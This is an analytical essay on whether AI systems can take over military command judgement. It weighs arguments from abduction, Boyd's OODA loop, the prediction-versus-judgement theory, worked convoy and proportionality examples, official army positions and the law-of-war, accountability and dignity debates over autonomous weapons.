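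The second premise, that machines only repeat patterns, no longer holds as a general claim. Hunter and Bowen were writing about what they called narrow AI and considered general AI science fiction. In 2026, however, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and computer science, for which there was no published solution to copy. These results also weaken the third premise, because a system that learned by induction can evidently produce ideas that are not in its data.

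Some military writers even consider abduction a strength of AI. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives an example in which soldiers supply the explanations and a model looks for evidence. The model flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the group may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then have the model search for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either explanation.

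Floridi and colleagues describe almost the opposite division of labour. They say language models readily produce plausible explanations but do not check them against reality unless someone connects the models to other systems. They distinguish weak abduction (coming up with a possible explanation) from strong abduction (choosing the best one). Models appear to do the weak kind, and they score close to people on tests that ask them to choose between given explanations. But Floridi and colleagues deny that this is real abduction and attribute the scores to training on text full of human reasoning. They see the need for other systems as confirming their view. An army, though, would buy the whole system, including the sensors and checking programs, and would care less about which part did the reasoning.

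The argument is stronger when evidence is scarce, shaped by the enemy and impossible to reproduce. Suppose the staff have three explanations for the vehicles in the valley and then detect new radio signals nearby. To update the probability of each explanation using Bayes' theorem, they would multiply its initial probability by the chance of such signals if it were true, then divide by the sum of the three products.

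| Explanation | Probability before the signals | Chance of the signals if true | Probability after | Probability after, if a feint would include fake signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding air defences | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Feint | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary disorder | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The signals make air defences the best explanation if the chance of seeing them in a feint is 0.20. But an enemy staging a feint might well set up fake radios, and if that raises the chance to 0.60, the feint becomes the best explanation. The staff may have only two or three earlier cases from which to estimate such numbers, and they can't rerun the day to see how often each explanation is right. The true explanation may also be missing from the table. If the crews are trying out a new formation against drones, the calculation can't identify that explanation, however much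 evidence there is, until a person or program adds it to the table.

Machines can now help to extend the list, but checking it is harder. A mathematical proof can be tested line by line, so a system can make thousands of bad guesses to find one good one. No such test exists for the valley. Pfaff points out that an operator can look at the sensor data to check whether a model has correctly identified a tank, but can't know in advance whether a course of action will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was a good choice, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

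The only remaining part of the abduction argument is therefore that explanations are hard to check, a difficulty human commanders share. Commanders may still cope better, for instance because they know the opponent or can send a trusted scout, but showing this requires comparing them with machines and cannot be done by logic alone. The argument now identifies something that present machines may do badly, and there is some reason to expect the weakness to last. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that most of AI's impressive applications were developed in commerce, and that AI depends on data while war is full of fog and friction.

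Hunter and Bowen also appeal to a stricter kind of limit, undecidability, which they call the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable when no program can correctly answer every case. They cite a proof that no program can work out the winner from every position in the card game Magic: The Gathering, because players can arrange the cards to imitate any computer. But a program that can't answer every case may still answer the ones an army meets, and nobody has shown that generals can answer the rest.

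### Can a machine orient itself?

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, bases his argument on John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He uses Boyd's later, fuller version, in which orientation shapes all the other steps. Boyd described orientation as a view of the world formed by genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. It affects what a commander notices and which options he considers, and the results of his actions change it in turn. Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably or safely complement people in understanding a strategic situation, let alone replace them.

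Part of this view is true by definition. If orientation requires human genes and a human upbringing, no machine will ever have it. A machine might still interpret a battle well, however. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and has presumably picked up much cultural tradition from it. Experiments could test whether that is enough.

Johnson's arguments about safety are better. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so a program would have to learn from simulations how an adversary might behave on the brink of one. Programs also pursue the goals their designers set, even when events have made those goals unwise. Johnson takes another argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex organisations. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene, and the usual remedy is fast central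 control. Complex systems need people on the spot who can deal with surprises. The two remedies are incompatible, and Johnson fears that networks of military algorithms will need both because they will be complex and tightly coupled.

Johnson doubts that armies can avoid these dangers by automating only routine work. NATO's transformation command and Johns Hopkins University have been developing a digital assistant to decide which casualties to treat first when there are too many to treat at once. It might save lives by reducing the errors of exhausted medics. But Johnson asks whether badly injured civilians would get lower priority after a large explosion, and whether soldiers would follow the ranking even if they could see it was wrong. Small tactical decisions can have strategic effects, so he thinks keeping AI at the tactical level will not contain the risks.

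Johnson's argument is a good case for caution with the systems he describes, but it does not show that a machine could never interpret a war. No living general has fought a nuclear war either, so human intuition about one is hard to trust. Johnson claims only that people have "a sporting chance" of judging clearly in the chaos, and he does not compare that chance with a machine's. His description of algorithms as static and isolated also fits current AI agents poorly, because they can look for new information and revise a plan. These agents have other faults, but engineers may be able to correct them. For example, Army War College staff found that language models had weak spatial reasoning and long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine.

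Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are concerned more with how machines affect the officers who use them than with what machines can do. Officers develop *coup d'œil* by making decisions themselves, and an officer who mostly accepts a program's recommendations gets little practice. They also warn of algorithmic monoculture, in which many headquarters share the same blind spots. The software's design can also hide political choices from the commander. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers write down their reasoning, practise challenging the machine and keep a way of working without it.

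The harm to officers could occur even if the machine's advice were excellent, so better software would not necessarily prevent it. But the argument depends on officers otherwise getting the practice, and most never command a large battle. Realistic simulations against a capable AI opponent might develop more judgement than automation erodes. In any case, the danger concerns how an army trains its officers and does not limit what a machine could do.

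### Fighting a digital picture of the enemy

An army can also calculate correctly about the wrong thing. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that armies increasingly fight a digital representation of the enemy. Sensors collect what they can measure, and software turns the data into targets without the context that would explain them. The process records that the enemy fights but leaves no room to ask why. Every army has a simplified picture of its enemy, even if only pins on a paper map. The danger is that the process runs so smoothly that nobody corrects the picture it is built on.

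Barrett-Taylor and Wilde borrow the historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, making the best use of time and labour, and efficacy, achieving the aim of the war. A headquarters that goes from finding 50 targets a day to 500 is more efficient, but it may be no closer to winning. They compare precision without the right aim to a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours behind.

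Much of the evidence for this view is historical. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos and attack North Vietnamese supply routes. The expensive project was at best mildly successful, partly because the enemy easily fooled the sensors. Precision weapons made up 8 per cent of the munitions American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003. Yet the strikes meant to kill senior Iraqi leaders failed and killed over 100 civilian bystanders, and years of targeting insurgents in Afghanistan did not prevent them from retaking the country. The American military also sent Human Terrain Teams to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge, but arguably set their work aside as remote surveillance and targeting came to dominate the campaigns.

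Efficient targeting did not deliver victory by itself in these cases. They don't show how the wars would have gone without it, and Afghanistan was lost for many reasons. The cases also mostly involve strikes from a distance, whereas an infantry company that holds a village learns about the enemy from patrols, prisoners and shopkeepers as well as sensors. Its headquarters, however, may still see only the information that can be displayed on a screen.

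The standard example of a wrong measure is the body count, the number of enemy dead, in the ground war in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had worked at Ford and brought its management methods to the Pentagon. Gallitelli explains that captured territory meant little in this war, so the body count seemed a better sign of progress. But units exaggerated it to please their superiors, and it did not measure how determined the Viet Cong were to go on. He also retells an old joke in which Pentagon officials fed every number they had into a computer in 1967, asked when they would win, and were told that they had won in 1965.

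The body count could be inflated, and even an accurate count did not show whether the enemy was getting weaker. Suppose a heavy sweep through a district kills 40 fighters but drives 50 villagers to join the enemy, while a light patrol kills 10 and drives 5 to join. The unit reports 60 dead from the sweep, so headquarters, if it knows about the 50 recruits, thinks the enemy has lost 10 fighters when it has gained 10. Drones that counted the dead accurately would correct that error. But a program set to maximise the true body count would still choose the sweep, by 40 to 10, although only the patrol leaves the enemy weaker.

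No machine, however powerful, could discover this second fault from the body count alone. This limit on calculation is real but narrow, because a program that also had the recruitment figures, and whose objective was to reduce the enemy's strength, would choose the patrol. Even that objective could be wrong if the war's purpose were a political settlement. People who look only at the body count would miss the fault too, and McNamara's Pentagon chose that measure without AI.

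Many officers apparently saw the problem. Gallitelli cites General Douglas Kinnard's *The War Managers*, which reported that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde think such measures persist anyway because targeting systems also help institutions control their own people, and because leaving out what sensors can't measure lets institutions pursue efficiency without facing awkward questions about its purpose. Better software would not remove that incentive, because somebody in the institution would still have to be willing to change what the program maximises.

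## The view that machines should predict and people should judge

A popular compromise leaves people to decide what a program should maximise and has machines fill in what the commander does not know. Avi Goldfarb, who teaches at a management school, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, set out the theory behind it in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They treat a military decision much as an economist would treat a business one.

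Goldfarb and Lindsay break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are what the army has observed. Prediction fills in missing information, including where the enemy is now as well as what he will do tomorrow. Judgement determines how good or bad each outcome would be. Action carries out the choice, and its results become new data. They match these parts to Boyd's observing, orienting, deciding and acting, although Boyd meant much more by orientation than statistical inference.

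Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning automates prediction but not judgement. Lindsay explains the difference in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* with a weather forecast. A program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you dislike carrying one. In an army, the most important judgements are about the objective and the limits on pursuing it, such as the rules of engagement. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI is of little help with these. They expect it to help somewhat with managing operations, which mixes prediction and judgement, but they don't think it can replace a leader who gives soldiers a reason to fight.

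### Why cheap prediction might make judgement more valuable

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so a fall in the price of bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI is making prediction cheaper, and that good data and clear judgement will therefore become more valuable. They see a precedent in guided weapons, which allowed smaller forces to achieve the effects of massed fire but required more complicated command.

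Suppose a brigade sends out 100 supply convoys a month and the enemy ambushes 5 of them. A detour always avoids the ambush but takes half a day longer. Without forecasts, all the convoys look alike, so the commander diverts either all of them or none, and diverting them all makes sense only if an ambush is worse than 20 delays. An officer who thinks an ambush is as bad as 5 delays and one who thinks it is as bad as 10 will therefore both divert none. Now suppose a program sorts the convoys by risk. The chance of an ambush is 1 per cent for 80 of them, 12 per cent for 15 and 48 per cent for 5. A detour is worthwhile if the chance of an ambush, multiplied by the number of delays an ambush equals, is more than 1. The first officer diverts the 5 convoys with a risk above 20 per cent, and the second diverts the 20 with a risk above 10 per cent. With forecasts, their disagreement affects the route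 of 15 convoys a month.

Better forecasts do not always have this effect. If the program could name the 5 convoys that the enemy was going to ambush, both officers, like anyone who thought an ambush worse than a delay, would divert only those 5. In this example, judgement matters most when forecasts are good enough to show that some convoys are at greater risk than others, but not good enough to settle which to divert. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most forecasts in combat to be poor because reliable data are scarce. That is plausible against an enemy who hides, but it depends on the sensors and the enemy and does not follow from the economics.

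Under this theory, who does the judging in an army also depends on how much cases vary. If a commander can decide in advance which action should follow each forecast, one judgement covers thousands of cases and authority moves to the top. If the cases vary too much for that, people near the front have to judge each forecast as it arrives. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a lot of these people. Their ideal corporal can see through the fog of war like one of Clausewitz's geniuses and can also reprogram a system when an unforeseen problem arises. Most armies cannot recruit many such corporals, so the theory is less reassuring for them than it first appears.

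### Four kinds of task

In this theory, whether a machine can take over a task depends on how good the data are, how clear the judgement is and how far people agree on it. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the examples of logistics, targeting errors, intelligence work and strategy, each of which has an equivalent in a brigade.

| | Plentiful, reliable data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage: ordering spare parts | Automation is risky: allocating fire |
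| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: responding to an ambush warning | People have the advantage: deciding whether to hold a town |

A program can order a brigade's replacement gearboxes because records show how fast its trucks wear them out and nobody disputes that the trucks need them. But even in supply, good software cannot make up for a bad plan. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, that no just-in-time supply system could have compensated for Russia's failure to plan for determined Ukrainian resistance.

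Allocating fire is dangerous to automate when the sensors give little idea of what is under a camouflage net. A program that can't tell a school bus from a missile launcher will fire on both. Automation is still just as tempting here, because the commander has already put a value on each target and so given the program a clear goal.

Even with good data, it can be hard to choose the right response to an ambush warning. Suppose a program uses drone video, radio signals and records of past attacks to estimate a 30 per cent chance of an ambush on a road at dawn. The estimate is the same for a convoy carrying tents as for one carrying blood to a field hospital, but the blood is more urgent, so somebody who knows about the hospital has to decide whether the convoy should go. According to hartpunkt's *Ukraine und NATO entwickeln gemeinsame KI-Lösungen zur Drohnenabwehr und Feuerunterstützung* (2026),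 Ukraine and NATO are developing models for two similar tasks, which are to forecast where the enemy will use drones and to help plan artillery fire.

Whether to hold a town is the hardest of the four. Few past battles closely resemble this one, and the answer depends on how many casualties holding the town would justify, what will happen to the people living there and what the government wants from the war.

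A task can move from one box to another. Russian and Ukrainian units have attacked each other's positions thousands of times along a fairly stable front, so data about such attacks are no longer sparse. A general can also make a judgement clearer by forbidding fire within 500 metres of a hospital. A task's box therefore depends on the particular war, and an army that sorted its tasks only once would soon have some of them in the wrong box.

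### Where good data and clear judgement come from

Lindsay's later article explains why these conditions are easier to meet in business than in war. Good data and clear judgement depend on institutions, by which he means the shared rules and tools that let people work together. The program that orders gearboxes works because, long before it was written, every gearbox had a stock number, every mechanic filled in the same form and a regulation stated when a truck was unfit to drive. The Soviet planners' norms similarly standardised march times and shell consumption. The enemy, however, follows none of these rules and has good reason to disrupt them.

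Lindsay concludes that the more institutionalised a task is, the easier it is to automate. His test is whether somebody can state the decision in advance as "if X then Y" and has plenty of data for telling whether X is true. The rule "if enemy infantry reach the wire, fire" is easy to state in advance, but at night, with friendly patrols coming back through the same gap, there may be too little data to tell whether the infantry are the enemy.

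Lindsay also checks whether war meets eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell think favour machine learning, including large sets of examples, clear feedback and a problem that changes slowly. He finds all eight hard to meet. The easiest is a tolerance for error, since commanders accept that some shells will miss, though they would accept much less error in a hostage rescue. If AI makes war faster, as many people expect, the problem will also change faster, which will undermine one of the conditions AI depends on.

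One of the eight conditions is that a task involve no long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense or varied background knowledge. This condition is now outdated, because language models draft military plans that require such reasoning. The conditions about examples and feedback have held up better, because even a more capable model has no results to learn from for battles that nobody has fought.

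Institutions also include the people who repair the software. Lindsay cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only after programmers have corrected it in the field, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. There would be no time for such corrections in a missile defence that had to win its war within 90 minutes. A land campaign usually lasts for months, so Parnas's objection applies less to it, provided the army keeps enough people near the front who can fix the software.

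### The official position

Senior officers in the United States and Germany now describe roughly this division of labour as their policy. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's October 2026 guidance, its vice chief of staff writes that technology will extend the army's reach while soldiers remain "our decisive advantage". The guidance also calls for AI to process sensor data and shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026).

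At a symposium on land forces in the Pacific in May 2026, Major General Cogbill, who commands the 11th Airborne Division, called AI a great tool that cannot replace "the command responsibility, the risk acceptance". Niel Thurgood, a retired lieutenant general, told the same panel that AI is there to assist the commander. DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026) identifies him as a senior vice president at Anduril, a defence company, so he has a commercial reason to reassure commanders. EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026) reports that Major General McPhail, who runs the army's network command, said people do the critical thinking and must not rely on AI too much.

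The German army chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, expressed the same view in March. *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* (Siebold, 2026) quotes him as saying that taking balanced decisions "will always remain with the human". He wants AI as an adviser, partly because he has seen Ukrainian command posts use four years of battle data to work out how the enemy behaved in similar situations and to recommend countermeasures. According to *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (The Straits Times, 2026), by September the German military was evaluating 30 such tools and hoped to have a prototype in the second quarter of 2027.

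Freuding's description already goes beyond prediction. The enemy's past behaviour is information, but recommending one countermeasure over the alternatives requires a standard that somebody has to supply. The German defence ministry's AI strategy has a similar gap. As the Bundeswehr (2026) summarises it, people are to go on making the *important* decisions, which leaves open who decides what is important. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* reports that American officers also want AI to enable "human decisions at machine speed". If people have to keep up with the machine, their part in the decision may have to be very small.

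Jensen and Kwon have the most developed proposal for fitting AI into mission command. A general can give a lieutenant a short order because both have studied the same battles and taken part in the same exercises. A machine would need a similar background, so they want the army to record map exercises, war games and visits to old battlefields as a "living inventory" of references. In what they call a dialogue between man and machine, a soldier would enter the objective, the purpose and any limits or preferences. The machine would return an estimate of whether the available means match the aim and how likely the mission is to succeed.

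To reach this goal, the proposal calls for clear rules for collecting and sharing data from the front, better teaching of tactics, basic data training for every soldier and constant simulation practice for headquarters. Most of these measures concern people, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory would predict. The proposal does not specify what should happen when the soldier and the machine reach different conclusions from the same past battle.

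### Following one decision through a headquarters

All these statements assume that the machine finishes predicting before the commander begins to judge. The main objection is that there is no point where one ends and the other begins, because software that filters reports and drafts options has already shaped the decision. E-International Relations compares this to a recipe, which determines much of a dinner's flavour before anyone eats.

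Suppose a colonel's brigade holds a town on a river, the enemy is approaching, and the colonel must decide by evening whether to stay. A program first sends the drones to watch the northern road, because its designers gave priority to enemy tanks. Thousands of reports come in overnight, and a filter passes on only those with more than a 30 per cent chance of being true. One report of bridging equipment to the south has a 20 per cent chance, so nobody sees it.

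The 20 per cent is a prediction, but the 30 per cent cut-off rests on a judgement that missing a true report is a little over twice as bad as reading a false one. If the colonel thinks missing a river crossing would be 20 times as bad as reading a false report, the cut-off should be about 5 per cent, and the report should be on the desk.

Next, the program drafts four plans. It scores them by days gained for the rest of the division and casualties suffered, then shows the colonel the best two.

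| Plan | Days gained | Expected casualties | Score if a day is worth 40 casualties | Score if a day is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold to the end | 6 | 300 | −60 | **180** |
| Counterattack | 5 | 270 | −70 | 130 |
| Hold for three days, then withdraw | 3 | 90 | **30** | **150** |
| Withdraw tonight | 0 | 10 | **−10** | −10 |

The colonel chooses between a short defence and an immediate withdrawal if a day is worth 40 casualties, and between a short defence and a fight to the end if it is worth 80. In both cases the machine only advises and the colonel formally decides. But whoever entered 40 has already ruled out a fight to the end for the town, and that person may have been a contractor's engineer who needed some number to make the software run. Experiments on how people use advice would be needed to tell whether the colonel would ask about the missing plans.

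The colonel picks the three-day defence and orders the withdrawal to begin sooner if the enemy reaches the railway. A program monitors the railway and sends the order when its sensors indicate tanks there. The colonel has stated the judgement in advance, as Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend for clear cases. This works well unless the tanks are decoys like those Ukraine has used, or the division has since asked the brigade to stay.

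Human staffs do all of this too. A captain who leaves a report out of the morning briefing also narrows the colonel's choice, usually without recording why. A program's cut-off is at least written down, and the colonel could change it from 40 to 80 and see the new list in seconds. This helps only if the colonel knows the cut-off exists and has permission to change it. The objection therefore shows that the phrase "AI advises and the commander decides" leaves it largely unclear who did the judging, but not that a machine staff is worse than a human one.

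Goldfarb and Lindsay could accept most of this. They write that people must choose which data to collect and which predictions to make, and they call it an open question who makes the judgements behind any given AI, and when. Their distinction between prediction and judgement is still useful for examining each step, because one can ask which numbers describe the world and which express a preference, but it does not divide a headquarters' work into one part for machines and another for people.

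Some reformers still want to separate prediction from judgement. *The Machine Staff*, in War on the Rocks, proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely sparing the part that coordinates it and answers for it. A smaller headquarters is easier to hide. But in the colonel's brigade, the staff who produced information also set the cut-off and the value of a day. Cutting them would remove the people most likely to notice that the numbers were wrong.

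The division of tasks between machines and people also changes as the machines improve. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Eubank, who leads the US Army's cyber command, says his headquarters reviews daily and weekly which tasks its AI agents may do alone and which need a person. For now a human checks all the work. His example is computer networks, where a mistake is often easier to undo than an artillery strike, but a land headquarters that added agents would face the same reviews.

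A program can also predict people's judgements. With records of someone leaving home on 300 cloudy mornings, it could predict fairly well whether they would take the umbrella. If Jensen and Kwon's inventory recorded a colonel's choices in hundreds of exercises, a program might forecast what the colonel would want done about the town, including how many casualties they would accept to gain a day. The forecast could be wrong if the situation was unlike any in the exercises, or if the colonel had since changed their mind. Where the program was usually right, the reason for still asking the colonel would have to be that the colonel has the authority to choose and must answer for the choice, rather than that only a person can work out the answer.

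## The view that some decisions must stay human however good the machines are

Some people hold that certain decisions in war must stay human however good the machines become. They can grant that a machine may one day identify targets better than any soldier and estimate the effects of a strike better than any staff, but they still object to letting its output settle whom an army kills. They reason that a program might forecast a colonel's choices almost perfectly and still have no right to make them, just as a poll that correctly predicts an election cannot replace the vote. Most of them accept programs that order gearboxes, and guns that shoot down incoming rockets without waiting for a person. They are concerned with force that may kill people, and their first arguments are legal.

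### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits how armies may fight, whatever the reason for the war. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of the rules described here. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that, under these rules, deciding on an attack involves more than identifying a target.

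Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only combatants and military objectives. Applying it takes more than recognising a rifle, because the law protects a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. If there is doubt, the protocol requires the attacker to treat him as a civilian.

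Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time, not how many people died.

The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

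Proportionality is the hardest of the three rules to turn into a calculation. It requires weighing civilian harm (deaths, injuries and ruined homes) against military advantage (ground gained, weapons destroyed and time saved), but the treaty doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes prosecutor in The Hague doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the two the same relative weight. It proposed asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided.

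### One set of numbers and two answers

Suppose the enemy has parked a rocket launcher beside a block of flats, within range of the ford where a brigade will cross tonight. The staff agree that the launcher will kill about ten soldiers during the crossing if they leave it alone, and that a heavy bomb and a guided shell each have a 0.9 chance of destroying it. They all expect the bomb to kill 12 civilians and the shell 5.

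The rule of precautions requires choosing the shell, because it offers the same chance of success with fewer civilian deaths. A program can make that comparison reliably. The remaining question is whether 5 civilian deaths are excessive in relation to an expected saving of 9 soldiers (0.9 × 10).

One officer gives a soldier's life and a civilian's life the same weight, so she would fire. Another points out that soldiers, unlike the residents, accept danger as part of their job and can shoot back. He would want to save at least three soldiers for each civilian killed, or 15 soldiers for 5 civilian deaths, so he would hold fire. Neither officer has made an arithmetic error. A computer can calculate that the strike saves 1.8 soldiers per civilian death, but it cannot determine whether that ratio is high enough to justify firing.

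| Situation | Soldiers saved per civilian death | Officer who requires 1 | Officer who requires 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing tonight, residents at home | 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 | Fire | Hold fire |
| Most residents have left, so the shell would kill 2 | 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 | Fire | Fire |
| Crossing moved upstream, so the launcher would kill only 2 soldiers | 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36 | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The facts lead the officers to agree in the second and third situations, where better forecasts would help them both, but cannot settle their disagreement in the first. The case is also easier than most because it counts the advantage in soldiers' lives. Lawyers dispute how far protecting one's own troops counts as military advantage, and a commander would usually care more about holding the far bank by morning, which has no obvious equivalent in lives.

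Real experts disagree in the same way. Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, put proportionality cases to military officers and academic specialists and found little agreement among them. This suggests that no program could learn the correct answer from expert opinion, because the experts do not share one. But it also means that people apply the rule inconsistently, and if the law allows both officers' judgements, it is hard to see why it would forbid a program that requires two soldiers per civilian. Defenders of human decision therefore have to explain why a person should make the choice, and why they should make it for each attack instead of once, in the program's settings.

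### Legal judgement and Arkin's reply

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, argues that the law places duties on people, so those who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must judge the particular target in the circumstances at the time. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, so the person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. If headquarters moves the crossing upstream an hour after launch, a strike that was arguably lawful becomes excessive, and the weapon may have no way of receiving that information. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, turned this into a general duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate in that particular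 case.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, compares armed robots with actual soldiers instead of ideal ones. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites an army survey in Iraq in which only 55 per cent of American soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Frightened and grieving people shoot too soon. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, even if it is destroyed as a result.

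Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that sits between the software that proposes a shot and the weapon that fires it. The governor blocks any shot that breaks a rule its programmers have encoded, such as a ban on firing near a hospital. For the remaining shots, it looks for the weapon and aiming point that would be effective with the least harm, and it still blocks the shot if the expected harm is too high for the military importance of the target. Arkin claims only that such machines could eventually follow the rules better than soldiers do, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

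His comparison is the right one for distinction and precautions. If a machine mistook half as many civilians for fighters, anyone who wanted to ban it would have to justify the deaths it would have prevented. For proportionality, however, the governor needs a figure for each target's importance and a limit on the harm that importance can justify. Someone has to set both, and the two officers in the launcher case would set them differently. Armies also rely on soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, while a program rejects only the orders its makers and owners have set it to reject.

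Supporters of automation can also point out that commanders already calculate. Before a planned strike, American staffs estimate civilian deaths from the weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people usually present at that hour. If the estimate is above a set cut-off, a more senior officer must decide. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, has said that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq the defence secretary or the president had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians.

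These estimates show that a formula can supply part of a proportionality judgement without people feeling that judgement has been lost. But they cover only the expected harm to civilians, not the military advantage it must be weighed against. The cut-off determines who decides, not what is excessive, since 5 deaths may be far too many for one rifleman and 31 may be acceptable to stop a missile aimed at a city. A headquarters that treats every strike below the cut-off as permitted has already replaced judgement with a fixed number, whether or not it uses AI.

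### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made accountability central to the debate. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom a court could justly blame. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes choose badly, and they cannot foresee everything it will learn. The commander did not control its choice. Punishing the machine makes little sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone be responsible for each death. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

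Many military lawyers would hold whoever fields the system responsible. Michael Schmitt (2013), then at the US Naval War College, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a human is still responsible for an attack even when no human takes part in that engagement. An officer who sends a weapon that cannot tell farmers from fighters into a farming village has made an unlawful attack, just as if he had shelled the village blindly. The US Army's rule that commanders can't delegate responsibility is consistent with this view.

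This reply works well for reckless officers but less well for careful ones. Suppose thorough tests show that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000, and an army uses it against 5,000 vehicles in a campaign. The army should expect about five wrongful strikes. Nobody intends them, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so there may be nobody to convict. Human error leaves similar gaps, as when a tired pilot misreads a map. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations even when no individual has committed a crime. Families would get compensation and governments would have a reason to be careful, but no particular person would have to answer for the deaths.

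Accountability is a weaker reason to require human approval of every strike than Sparrow supposed, because an army can name a responsible officer in advance. But blaming that officer is fair only if the officer understood how the weapon would behave and could limit where, when and against what it operated. The argument therefore supports those limits even where it does not support human approval of each strike.

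### The dignity of those killed

Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. A machine cannot die or understand what it means to take a life, and its victim can't appeal to it for mercy. The ICRC similarly argued in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that how people come to be killed matters as well as the result. This objection applies to a flawless machine as much as to an error-prone one, so of the three arguments it depends least on what machines can do.

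The dignity objection also applies to much of ordinary war. A gun crew shelling a map square does not consider the people in it individually, and those people cannot surrender to a shell. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, concluded that opponents should not rest their case on dignity alone, partly because the objection applies to other weapons too. Its defenders may answer that someone decided that shelling this square tonight was worth the deaths. But an officer who releases an autonomous weapon over the same square for an hour has made a similar decision. The two decisions differ greatly only when the weapon is released over a much larger area for much longer, such as a province for a month.

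Acting on the argument from dignity can also lead to more deaths. If strikes approved by people killed 20 civilians in a campaign and strikes by machines would have killed 10, insisting on human approval would mean accepting 10 more deaths. Some people would accept that, just as they would reject torture even if it saved lives. Others would doubt that letting 10 more people die respects their dignity. The argument is perhaps most persuasive when software draws up a list of named individuals to kill, because the attacker is then singling people out and could have considered each of them.

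### What American rules require

War on the Rocks points out that no American rule requires a human to be "in the loop" for every attack, though officials and commentators often refer to one. They have in mind Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version.

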